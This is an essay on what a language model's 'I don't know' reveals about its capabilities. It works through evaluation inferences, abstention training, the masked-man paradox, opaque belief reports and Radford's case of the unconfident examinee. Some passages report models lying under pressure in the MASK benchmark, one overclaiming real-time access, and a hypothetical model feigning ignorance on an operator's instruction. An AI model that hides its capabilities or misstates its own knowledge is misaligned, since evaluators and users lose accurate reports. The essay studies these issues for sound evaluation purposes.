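# What an AI system's statement that it does not know shows about its capabilities

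## The inference and the assumptions it needs

Artificial intelligence systems that answer questions in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes reply that they do not know something or cannot do what a user asks. Such a reply is *stated ignorance*. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test what these systems can do in capability evaluations, and the results affect whether a developer releases a system and with what safeguards. When a system states ignorance in such a test, the evaluator has to interpret the statement, and the obvious reading is that the system lacks the ability.

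Suppose an evaluator is testing a language model on food chemistry and asks for the molecular formula of E330, a common additive. The model replies, "I don't know." The evaluator enters in the results that the model cannot give this compound's formula. Hardly anyone would notice a step between the reply and the entry, but there are several:

- *Premise.* Asked for the formula of E330, the model states that it does not know.
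- *Sincerity.* The statement matches what the model takes to be true of itself.
- *Self-knowledge.* The model is right about its own ignorance.
- *Equivalence.* A model that is ignorant under this question is ignorant under every equivalent question.
- *Necessity.* Without the knowledge, the model cannot do the task.
- *Conclusion.* The model cannot give the compound's formula.

The evaluator observed only the premise. The four lines in the middle are assumptions, and the argument needs all four. E330 is citric acid, C6H8O7. Sincerity fails if the model can give the formula but its operator has told it to say it does not know the answers to chemical questions. Self-knowledge fails if the model judges that it does not know the formula but writes C6H8O7 every time the evaluator insists on a best guess. Equivalence fails if the model does not connect the code number with citric acid but gives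 the formula when asked about citric acid by name. The ancient argument about a masked man involves the same problem, since someone can know a man and not recognize him in a mask. Necessity fails if the model has never stored the formula but can look it up with a search tool. In each case, the other three assumptions can hold and the reply is the same, but the entry in the results is false.

### Where the words "I don't know" come from

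A language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, draws the next token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers produce such a function. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The result, a base model, has absorbed a broad range of information but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. That training is called *post-training*, and it includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prepared examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable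 outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human preferences. The public usually uses a system, which joins one or more models to a chat interface, filters and tools such as web search.

Developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" during post-training. In R-Tuning, which *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies, the trainer finds questions that the model cannot answer correctly and trains it on them with "I don't know" as the target answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) likewise defines an unknown question as one that the initial model answers incorrectly. This rule is practical, but a trainer who uses it treats failure under particular prompts as ignorance and teaches the model to report it, so the inference's equivalence assumption is already built into the training data. *KARL*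 (2026) also objects that supervised methods of this kind lead a model to memorise patterns of refusal instead of learning a boundary that moves with its knowledge.

How often a model abstains, or gives no substantive answer, depends on its training as well as on what it knows. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested three models that take images as well as text, using questions that the image did not settle. Two training methods produced refusal rates between 84 and 95 percent. Another method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, produced 31 percent in one model and 89 percent in another. Training can also reduce abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises earlier findings that optimising for helpfulness suppresses refusal even on unanswerable questions, and that fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at abstaining.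 In *The Polite Liar* (2025), DeVilling blames the human raters whose preferences steer reinforcement learning for marking down answers that admit uncertainty. One of DeVilling's examples is a commercial model that gave the time in Tokyo to the minute in October 2024 and admitted only when challenged that it had no real-time access.

Models learn to decline requests that look dangerous as well as questions they can't answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that they usually learn these two kinds of refusal in different training stages and from different data. A user sees only the wording of the reply, which may not reveal which training produced it.

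### What it takes to have a capability

Whether a model fails when it declines to answer depends on what a capability is. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) starts from the difference between competence and performance. Its running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may do poorly in a badly lit room, but nobody would conclude that the bad light had taken away his ability.

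Harding and Sharadin's proposal, the conditional analysis of model abilities, is roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to try. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (the prompt, the sampling method and so on) under which, across a range of test questions, the model's output succeeds whenever aiming at the task best explains that output. Under their test for trying, which doesn't assume that the model has a will, an output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the phrasing does. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will give the right sum for 23 + 34, but it will also give 57 for 24 + 34, so it was not adding. The evaluator discards the outputs that aren't attempts and scores the rest.

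In the chemistry example, swapping E330 for E300, which is vitamin C, changes the correct formula, but the reply "I don't know" may well stay the same. By this test, the reply is not an attempt to give a formula, though it may be a good attempt at a different task, reporting what one knows. The evaluator scored the reply as a failure, but the analysis would discard it, because an abstention may show only that the model did not try.

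Harding and Sharadin think that reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly changes how often a model tries to do something, and mostly doesn't change whether it would succeed if it tried. They point out that suitable prompts, or a little further training, bring back behaviour that the feedback had suppressed. Their main example is hate speech, which developers suppress on purpose. Whether the same holds for factual questions is an empirical matter, and in some cases a model that says "I don't know" may be unable to answer.

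*Elicitation* is an evaluator's use of prompts, tools, sampling and training to try to bring out what a model can do. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples in the prompt help get the model to try the right task, while prompting it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it tries. Training is a harder case because, strictly speaking, it yields a new model. But if the model needs very little training to succeed, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through explicit training.

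Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a difficult case for the conditional analysis. If training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. One possible repair, which they take from work on human abilities, is to require that the model have a practically available action by which it would succeed. They also advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. Discarding abstentions does not show that the model would have answered those questions correctly, and if it abstains on every question, the evaluator has nothing to score.

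A rival view holds that performance in ordinary use is what counts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) comes close to this view. It defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions, without mentioning whether the model is trying. There are good reasons for the view. A model that has stored the right drug doses but always declines to give them is no help to a nurse. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which results in tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. This is a reason to distrust abilities that appear only under an evaluator's special arrangements. But the rival view does not justify the entry about E330. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop* itself treats a single failed item as an observation and not a diagnosis, since ambiguous wording or an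 accident of generation may have caused the failure.

The two views are closer than they look. Harding and Sharadin allow for "deployment-specific" abilities, which are what a model can do under the conditions it will meet in practice, as fixed by the evaluator. A *capability* is then what a system would reliably do if it attempted the task under stated conditions, and evaluators can report separately how often it makes the attempt. This separation matters for safety because a later user may find a prompt that gets the system to attempt the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) studies such tendencies in their own right, including ultracrepidarianism, the habit of pronouncing on matters beyond one's competence.

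### How to test a machine for sincerity

A statement is *sincere* when it matches what other evidence indicates the system takes to be true, and when the system does not make it to mislead or merely to follow a rule against answering. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison on a large scale. Each of its 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. One prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement. The researchers then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. Another language model identifies the position each reply takes. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie.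 A model that consistently states a false belief is classed as inaccurate but honest.

Among ten models that Ren and colleagues list, all from early 2025 or before, the share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. To check the method, the researchers compared its automated results with hand labels on 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4 percent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterward, out of role, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6 percent of cases.

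However, MASK would not count it as a lie if a model knew the poverty rate but denied knowing it. Ren and colleagues record a non-committal reply under pressure as evasion, and a claim of ignorance under neutral questioning as "no belief". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found a related problem, that MASK undercounts lies because models often lie about something other than the proposition being tested, though it considers this less of a problem when the benchmark is used to compare models.

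In principle, the method is easy to extend to "I don't know." An evaluator can compare that reply with the model's replies to neutral questions, and a consistent, definite answer to those is a reason to doubt the claim of ignorance. But the mismatch could mean either that the model was hiding the answer or that the neutral question elicited a fact that the original wording did not. In the second case, the model was sincere and the equivalence assumption failed. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator would have to keep the wording of the factual question identical and vary only the pressure.

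Some philosophers would reject this inference at an earlier step. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models are trained throughout to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens, not about additives or poverty rates. On that view, a model's "I don't know" is neither sincere nor insincere. DeVilling denies that models have beliefs but thinks one can still assess their outputs as knowledge claims by asking whether the system has the evidence to back them.

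Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked for 16 different outputs on each case, some probabilities and some decisions. From part of a model's replies they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much less well for weaker ones. This leaves open whether models believe anything in the philosopher's sense, but it does give the sincerity test something to measure, at least in the stronger models, although these beliefs were about patients and players and not about the model's own knowledge.

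Evidence on how well models understand assertion is less encouraging. Asserting a sentence means vouching that you believe it, which reading it aloud does not. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," which are absurd to assert but fine to read aloud. The models mostly recognised this difference, but their judgements about what a speaker must believe were inconsistent with their own choices of what to say. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. A model's trained "I don't know" could likewise be closer to reading aloud than to vouching for a belief, and the words alone would not show this.

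### Proof and evidence

An argument is deductively valid if there is no possible case in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. The inference from "the model states that it does not know" to "the model lacks the capability" is invalid, as the four stories about citric acid show. Adding the four assumptions makes it valid, but the assumptions are then open to doubt. The model's statement can still be evidence that it lacks the capability, just as a fuel gauge at empty gives drivers good reason to look for a petrol station without proving that the tank is empty. This comparison holds even if models have no beliefs, since a fuel gauge has none either.

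What makes a reading good evidence is that it comes up more often when the thing is so than when it is not. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds that the model lacks the ability, given "I don't know" = prior odds × (chance of "I don't know" if it lacks the ability ÷ chance of "I don't know" if it has it)

The fraction at the end measures the strength of the evidence, and training can change both its numerator and its denominator. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports figures that give a rough illustration. Fine-tuning for abstention raised the rate at which one 7-billion-parameter model correctly declined unanswerable questions from 57.0 to 89.7 percent, but it also lowered the share of answerable questions the model attempted from at least 78.7 percent to 42.7 percent. If every missing attempt was an abstention, the fraction is 89.7 ÷ 57.3, or about 1.6, for the tuned model and at least 57.0 ÷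 21.3, or about 2.7, for the untuned one. Someone who starts at even odds that a question is beyond the model should move to about 61 percent after an "I don't know" from the tuned model, and to at least 73 percent after one from the untuned model.

These odds describe questions in one benchmark, where answerability is only a stand-in for ability, and they should not be applied to other models. The model that admitted ignorance more readily gave weaker evidence each time it did so. *DeclineCraft* also gives a likely reason. The tuned model had learned to abstain whenever the documents supplied with a question did not state the answer, while the benchmark also accepted answers from the model's own knowledge. An evaluator who knew of that rule would take the model's "I don't know" to mean that the documents did not state the answer.

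## The masked man and the winning card: what "I do not know who" leaves open

The equivalence assumption, that a model ignorant under one question is ignorant under every equivalent question, has a counterpart in a famous ancient puzzle:

- I know who my father is.
- I do not know who the masked man is.
- Therefore, the masked man is not my father.

Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), an ancient collection of lives of the philosophers, credits a puzzle called *The Veiled Figure* to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived in the fourth century BCE, but gives only the title. The satirist Lucian's *Vitarum auctio* (1915 edition), a comic sketch in which philosophers are up for sale, supplies an argument to go with it. A Stoic shows off to a buyer, who knows his own father but would not know a man standing there under a veil. The veiled man turns out to be the father, so the Stoic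 declares that the buyer does not know his own father. The buyer replies that he would take off the veil and find out. The argument must go wrong somewhere, because a man can put on a veil without ceasing to be anyone's father.

The Stoic's conclusion differs from the one in the list above, but both arguments wrongly assume that these three statements cannot all be true: I know who my father is, I do not know who the masked man is, and the masked man is my father. The modern version concludes from the first two that the masked man is not my father. The Stoic concludes from the last two that the buyer does not know his own father. If all three can be true together, both arguments fail. Oxford University Press' *Eubulides and his paradoxes* (2017), which tells the story with a hooded man and a brother, reports that philosophers still have no general consensus on how to solve it. That dispute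 is about how to explain the mistake, and it is much easier to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

### The step that fails

The argument seems to rest on Leibniz's law: if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. So if x has a property that y lacks, they are different things. A detective who knows that the burglar is left-handed and the butler is not can rule out the butler. The masked-man argument looks just like the detective's, with "being someone whose identity I know" in place of left-handedness.

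The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* distinguishes Leibniz's law, which is about objects, from a rule about words. The rule allows anyone who accepts "Istanbul is Constantinople" to replace one name with the other in any sentence. This is usually harmless, since if Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so does Constantinople. But the rule fails when the sentence is about the name rather than the city, since "Istanbul" has eight letters and "Constantinople" does not. That difference doesn't show that there are two cities, so Leibniz's law still holds.

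A single possible case is enough to show that the masked-man argument is invalid. Suppose the speaker is Clara, whose father is Adam. Either Adam or a man called Ben is behind the mask, and for all Clara knows it could be either. There are then two possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that fit what she knows:

| | Clara's father | The masked man |
|---|---|---|
| World A (the actual one) | Adam | Adam |
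| World B | Adam | Ben |

Clara knows whatever is true in both worlds. She knows who her father is, because Adam is her father in both. She does not know who the masked man is, because no single man wears the mask in both. In World A, where she actually is, the masked man is her father, so both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

This does not violate Leibniz's law. In World A, Adam is one man with one set of properties. Whether Clara "knows who he is" depends on which description of him the sentence uses, and on whom that description picks out in World B as well as in World A, so it is not a property of Adam alone, as having a beard is.

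Aristotle, in *Sophistical Refutations*, diagnosed the fault differently. His example is a man called Coriscus, whom someone knows but does not recognise in a mask or at a distance. Being masked is an "accident" of Coriscus, something that happens to be true of him, and Aristotle held that only things that are one in essence must share all their attributes. He also considered the reply that a person can know and not know the same thing in different respects, as when someone knows that a thing is white but not that it is musical. He rejected that reply here because the person knows both that the figure is approaching and that Coriscus is Coriscus. That seems right, since the person has not connected the two. But Aristotle's own solution limits which attributes a thing keeps when it is described in another way, and the table shows that Leibniz's law needs no such limit.

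### Knowing something of a person and knowing it under a description

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the problem its modern form in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains it with the Superman stories, treated as fact. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong. She does not seem to believe that Clark Kent is strong, although Clark Kent is Superman. Frege's answer was that a name has both a bearer and a sense, which is a way of presenting that bearer. After "Lois believes that", a name stands for its sense rather than its bearer. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different senses, so exchanging them changes what the sentence is about and can change whether it is true.

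The American philosopher W. V. Quine called such positions referentially opaque. An *opaque context* is a part of a sentence where replacing one name for a thing with another can change whether the whole sentence is true. One example in his *Notes on Existence and Necessity* is a report of ignorance, "Philip is unaware that Tully denounced Catiline." Tully is another name for the Roman orator Cicero, but "Philip is unaware that Cicero denounced Catiline" is no doubt false. Likewise, a model can be unaware that E330 has the formula C6H8O7 while being aware that citric acid has it.

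Opacity creates a difficulty because people want to talk about the person, not just the description. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), Quine describes Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he takes for a pillar of the community. Both are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy? He sincerely denies it when asked about Ortcutt by name. But if belief reports were only about descriptions, nobody could say that there is a particular man whom Ralph suspects, which is different from saying that Ralph thinks there are spies.

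Quine therefore distinguished two kinds of report. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" relates Ralph to a whole statement, so replacing the description with another of the same man can make the report false. "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" relates Ralph, Ortcutt and the attribute of being a spy, so it stays true whatever anyone calls Ortcutt. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, but Ralph isn't irrational, because he never combines the two into the belief that one man both is and is not a spy. Philosophers call belief of a person *de re* and belief under a description *de dicto*.

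Clara sees a man in a mask and does not realize he is her father. She knows of her father that he is wearing a mask, but she does not know that her father is wearing a mask. A results table entry that reads "does not know the formula of E330" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the model cannot give the formula when the compound is called E330, or that there is a compound whose formula the model cannot give under any name. The reply "I don't know" directly supports only the first reading.

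### What counts as knowing who

Clara's two worlds already use a definition that the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the first systematic formal study of these notions. Aloni, in *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic*, takes it as a starting point. "a knows who b is" becomes

∃x Kₐ(b = x)

If "b" refers to the same individual in every world that fits what a knows, then there is some individual x such that a knows that b is x.

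The order of the symbols matters. Everyone who thinks about it knows that the shortest spy is a spy, but few people know of anyone in particular that he or she is a spy. Hintikka's logic blocks the step from the description to a person, and allows it if one more thing is true, namely that the thinker knows who fits the description:

∃x K(x = t) → (Kφ(t) → ∃x Kφ(x))

Here t is a description such as "the shortest spy" and φ is whatever the thinker knows about the person described. A thinker who knows who that person is can therefore turn knowledge about whoever fits the description into knowledge about a particular individual.

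Hintikka knew that the formula did not settle when people ordinarily count as knowing who someone is, and in a footnote he called the criteria "highly variable". Steven Boër and William Lycan made this variation the subject of their book *Knowing Who* (1985). According to the description carried by the bookseller Angus & Robertson, the book's main contention is that knowing who someone is means knowing that the person is F, where F is a predicate that is important for the purposes set by context. A name may be enough for addressing an envelope but useless for meeting a stranger at a station. In one of their examples, someone says that a man called Alphonse does not know who he is, because he is the rightful heir to the Albanian throne. Alphonse lacks the description that matters to the succession, though he is not confused about which person he is.

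As Aloni points out, this sentence is a problem for Hintikka's original formula. If "you" refers to Alphonse in every world, then "you don't know who you are" could be true only if Alphonse did not know that he is himself. Hintikka later distinguished two methods of identifying individuals. Knuuttila (2018), in *Questions of epistemic logic in Hintikka*, describes one as public or descriptive and the other as perspectival, meaning that it depends on the observer's point of view. Aloni's card game shows how methods of this kind differ in a situation small enough to check by hand.

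### The winning card

Two cards, the Ace of Hearts and the Ace of Spades, lie face down, and the player does not know which is which. She must choose one. She knows that she wins $10 if she chooses the Ace of Hearts and loses $10 if she chooses the Ace of Spades. Does she know which card is the winning card?

If a friend wants to learn the game, she knows which card wins and can tell the friend that it is the Ace of Hearts. If the friend wants to know where to bet, she doesn't know which card wins, because it may be on the left or on the right. Aloni and Jacinto, in *Knowing who*, use a version where Spades wins, and note that "John knows which card is the winning card" is true as a reply to "Does John even know the rules of the game?" and false as a reply to "Do you think John will win?" They trace the difference to the word "which", because the question calls for different answers in the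 two conversations. A higher or lower standard of proof doesn't explain the difference, they add, since it remains even if the standard for knowledge stays the same.

Aloni's explanation is that the player can identify the cards by suit or by position. The formal name for such a *way of identifying* is a conceptual cover. Its building blocks are concepts, and a concept is a function that picks out one individual in each world. "The card on the left" is a concept, and it picks out Hearts in some worlds and Spades in others. A set of concepts CC is a conceptual cover if, in each world, each individual is the value of exactly one concept in the set. With W for the set of worlds and D for the set of individuals, this is

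∀w ∈ W, ∀d ∈ D, ∃!c ∈ CC: c(w) = d

where ∃! means "there is exactly one". {left, right} is a cover of the two cards, and so is {Hearts, Spades}. The mixture {left, Spades} is not. If the Ace of Spades is on the left, this set counts it twice and leaves out the Ace of Hearts altogether. The condition makes a cover behave like a list of the individuals themselves, each under one label, and not like a heap of overlapping descriptions.

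Before the player learns the rules, four worlds are possible:

| World | Left card | Right card | Winning card |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Hearts | Spades | Spades, on the right |
| w2 | Spades | Hearts | Hearts, on the right |
| w3 | Hearts | Spades | Hearts, on the left |
| w4 | Spades | Hearts | Spades, on the left |

When she learns that Hearts wins, she can rule out w1 and w4, which leaves w2 and w3. Aloni's version of Hintikka's formula for "she knows which card is the winning card" is

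∃zₙ K(zₙ = c)

where c stands for "the winning card" and the index n says which cover the variable z ranges over. To evaluate it, one looks for a single concept in that cover that picks out the winning card in both w2 and w3.

- *By position, {left, right}.* "Left" picks out the winner in w3 but not in w2. "Right" picks it out in w2 but not in w3. Neither works in both, so the formula is false.
- *By suit, {Hearts, Spades}.* "Hearts" picks out the winner in w2 and in w3, so the formula is true.
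- *By role, {the winning card, the losing card}.* "The winning card" picks out the winner everywhere, so the formula is true, but only trivially.

If a card could be identified by its role, anyone could claim to know which card wins. Aloni excludes this by appealing to the ordinary rules of conversation, since nobody who asks which card is the winning card wants to hear that it is the winning card. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the formula alone does not determine the cover, which also depends on the conversation.

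Neither suit nor position is the better way to know. Suppose that the player had never learned the rules but a reliable onlooker had told her that the left card wins. Then w3 and w4 remain. "Left" picks out the winner in both, while "Hearts" does so only in w3, so the verdicts are reversed. She would win the $10 without being able to name the winning suit. A player who knows the rules and wants to win needs to learn which card is which, and Aloni can write this down as well:

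∀xₙ ∃yₘ K(xₙ = yₘ)

For every card under one cover, there is a card under the other that she knows to be the same. This is trivially true if both covers are the same. If one identifies cards by suit and the other by position, it requires knowledge that the player who knows only the rules lacks.

Philosophers disagree about what determines the cover, or way of identifying. Aloni and Jacinto set out three options: the speaker's situation, the circumstances in which the statement is evaluated, and the situation of whoever later assesses it. The choice could matter for an evaluation of an AI system, because the person who writes "does not know" in a table and the person who reads it a year later may have different purposes. It is safest to record the way of identifying along with the answer.

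### The premise that would repair the argument

Clara's argument becomes valid with the added premise that, if the masked man were her father, she would know it. Suppose the masked man is her father. By the new premise, she knows that he is. She also knows who her father is, so there is a particular man, Adam, whom she knows to be her father. She therefore knows that the masked man is Adam, and so she knows who the masked man is. But she does not know who he is, so the masked man is not her father.

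For every argument of this kind to work, the premise would have to be that Clara would recognise her father under any description. Hardly anyone meets this condition. Her father may be the oldest passenger on this morning's bus or the next person to telephone her, and Clara would have to know every such fact about him. The proof also assumes that she puts two pieces of knowledge together. In standard epistemic logic everyone does this, but real people sometimes fail to.

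Aloni's system shows where recognition comes free. Within a single cover, if two variables pick out the same individual, the thinker knows that they do:

xₙ = yₙ → K(xₙ = yₙ)

The principle fails with two different covers. In World A, "Clara's father" and "the masked man" both pick out Adam, so they cannot both belong to one cover, because it would count Adam twice. Aloni makes the same point about "the man in the brown hat" and "the man on the beach" in Quine's story. The masked-man argument therefore depends on recognition across two ways of identifying, which the logic does not provide.

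Clara's ignorance of the identity is not enough, however, to explain why the argument fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about Lois Lane. The rule for swapping names requires only that the identity be true, not that anyone know it. Lois's ignorance explains why she does not conclude that Clark Kent can fly, but not how the rule could lead from truths to a falsehood. Explaining that requires an account of how names function inside a report of belief, such as Frege's.

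Recognition can also be good without being perfect. Suppose that Clara would recognise her father behind a mask four times out of five, and would never mistake a stranger for him. If she fails to recognise the masked man, the odds that he is her father fall to a fifth of what they were. Not knowing who he is then gives her fairly good evidence that he is someone else. The strength of that evidence depends entirely on how well she recognises her father in a mask, and someone who had never seen him in one would have little idea what figure to use.

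### From a man's identity to a model's ability

The modern masked-man argument and the evaluator's inference both treat ignorance of a thing under one description as ignorance of the thing itself. But the modern argument's conclusion is that two men are distinct, while the evaluator's is that the model lacks an ability. Lucian's version is a closer match, because the Stoic goes from "you do not know the veiled man" to "you do not know your father", much as the evaluator goes from "the model does not know the formula of E330" to "the model cannot give this compound's formula".

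The parallel is limited because what a model can do often depends on what it knows, whereas the masked man's identity does not depend on what Clara knows. A model's statement of ignorance therefore bears more directly on its ability than Clara's ignorance does on who the man is. In the card game, the player who knows only the rules can do no better than guess while the cards are face down, so she wins half the time and her average gain is zero. If she says that she does not know which card to point to, an observer would be right to conclude that she cannot reliably pick the winner, but wrong to conclude that she does not know the rules or would do badly with the cards face up.

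The inference is therefore stronger when the question and the task identify things in the same way. A food company might want a system that turns E numbers into formulas, given only the numbers. A model that cannot connect E330 with citric acid lacks the capability under those conditions, however well it knows the chemistry of citric acid. But if users will ask about ingredients by name, the company learns very little from the same "I don't know". The results table needs to show which of these tasks the entry is about.

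The invalid inference also does not show that the ability is present. Clara's two worlds prove only that the masked man could be her father, and in World B he is Ben. Lucian's buyer had the right idea, to take off the veil. An evaluator can do something similar by asking about the same thing under another description, such as who wrote a text instead of who the user is. All of this concerns a speaker who is sincere and right about what she knows under the description in the question. Someone who says she does not know the answer and then answers the very same question correctly has made a different mistake, about her own knowledge.

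### If the names are interchangeable after all

Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Naive Russellians, would reject Frege and Quine's account of Lois Lane. The encyclopedia lists Nathan Salmón and Scott Soames among them, though Soames has since altered his view somewhat. They hold that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, even after "believes that". Lois therefore does believe that Clark Kent is strong, because she believes it of Superman, who is Clark Kent. Saying so sounds false because it suggests that she would agree to the sentence "Clark Kent is strong". Similarly, "John is sober today" is true but misleading if John never drinks.

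One reason to hold the view is that Frege's theory handles some ordinary reports badly. If Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics," we can't tell from the word "I" how Alice thinks of him. The report seems to be about Bob himself, not a way of presenting him.

Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?*, analyses belief through guises, which are ways of taking a proposition. A person believes a proposition p if there is some guise under which she grasps p and inwardly assents to it. She withholds belief if there is some guise under which she grasps p and does not assent:

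- believes p: ∃g [x grasps p by means of g ∧ BEL(x, p, g)]
- withholds belief from p: ∃g [x grasps p by means of g ∧ ¬BEL(x, p, g)]

Lois assents under the guise that goes with "Superman" but not under the one that goes with "Clark Kent". She would lack the belief only if she assented under no guise.

The encyclopedia defines Converse Disquotation as the principle that if someone sincerely, reflectively and competently withholds assent from a sentence, that person does not believe what the sentence expresses. Naive Russellians replace it with a weaker principle, on which withheld assent shows only that there is at least one way of taking the proposition under which the person does not accept it. They think using the original principle is like concluding that Sally did not walk to school because she did not walk there naked. An evaluator who accepts the weaker principle cannot conclude from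 one "I don't know" that the system lacks the knowledge.

The Naive Russellian view has problems. Its defenders usually say that a report such as "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" conveys something false without stating it. On the standard theory of such hints, listeners must be able to work them out from what the speaker said, and it is doubtful that ordinary speakers do this with belief reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ignorance of identities* explains that Naive Russellians also have difficulty saying what Lois is ignorant of. In their view, believing that Superman is Clark Kent is the same as believing that Superman is Superman, and she surely believes that. They also cannot simply say that she does not know that the two names refer to one man, since a two-year-old with no concept of reference could be confused in the same way.

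The view would not make the masked-man argument valid, because "the masked man" is a description and not a name. It would matter for E330 if "E330" and "citric acid" are two names of one compound. Suppose a model says it does not know the formula of E330 and then, asked about citric acid, writes C6H8O7. On Frege's account, the model was right about its ignorance, and the equivalence assumption failed. If Salmón's analysis of belief extends to knowledge, the model knew the formula of E330 all along, and the self-knowledge assumption failed. The evaluator's entry is wrong on both accounts, and the same test exposes the error. But a study of how often models are right when they say "I don't know" would have to score this reply as correct on Frege's account and as an error on Salmón's.

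## People who say they do not know and then answer correctly

In 1966 the British philosopher Colin Radford published an example of someone who seems wrong about his own ignorance. A student named Jean feels quite certain that he knows no English history. When someone presses him for dates, he thinks he is guessing, but many of his answers are right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. Jean is surprised and concludes that he knew some English history after all. He had once learned the dates and never forgotten them.

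Jean was sincere, and his questioner did not switch to another description of the queen, so the self-knowledge assumption seems to be wrong. But this follows only if Jean knew the date. Radford's "Knowledge—By Examples" started a long argument about whether he did, because it used Jean's case against the widely held view that nobody can know something without believing it.

*The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates two claims that Radford made. The first is that Jean did not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, since he thought he was guessing. The second is that he still knew it, since someone who gets most of a series of questions right has not just been lucky. Some philosophers reply that Jean did believe it tacitly, without thinking that his belief amounted to knowledge. Others reply that he was too unsure to know it, in which case he was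 right that he did not know, and still answered correctly.

The philosopher David Armstrong thought the case too unclear to test a definition of knowledge. He wanted to build a theory on "securer evidence" and then see what it implied about Jean, as Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) recount in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*. Radford answered nearly twenty years later that perhaps the case was clear, and that philosophers had learned their definition from too few kinds of example. Armstrong also suggested why people might misjudge Jean, as Rose and Schaffer (2012) report in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*. Jean might believe that Elizabeth died in 1603 and also, inconsistently, that she did not. People who notice the second belief could wrongly conclude that he lacks the first.

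### Asking people who are not philosophers

If a philosophical education explains why so few philosophers agreed with Radford, people without one should agree with him more often. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this by giving a short questionnaire to passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. In their version of the story, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. Just as she reaches the question about that date, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, cannot recall the date, and writes "1603" as a guess.

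Thirty people read the story and said whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 87 percent said she did. Another thirty said whether she believed it, and only 37 percent said she did. The researchers also wrote four quite different stories, including one about a professor who sincerely says that athletes are as capable as other students but treats them as if they weren't. Across all five stories, 77 percent of respondents credited the character with knowledge and 41 percent with belief, although the gap was statistically significant in only three.

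When Kate wrote 1613 instead, a wrong date that she could not have known, only 27 percent said she believed it. This suggests that people don't avoid "believes" simply because "knows" is stronger and also fits. However, 77 percent said Kate "thought" that Elizabeth died in 1603, which is harder to explain because "think" is the everyday word for believing. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that these respondents took "thought" to mean something like "guessed".

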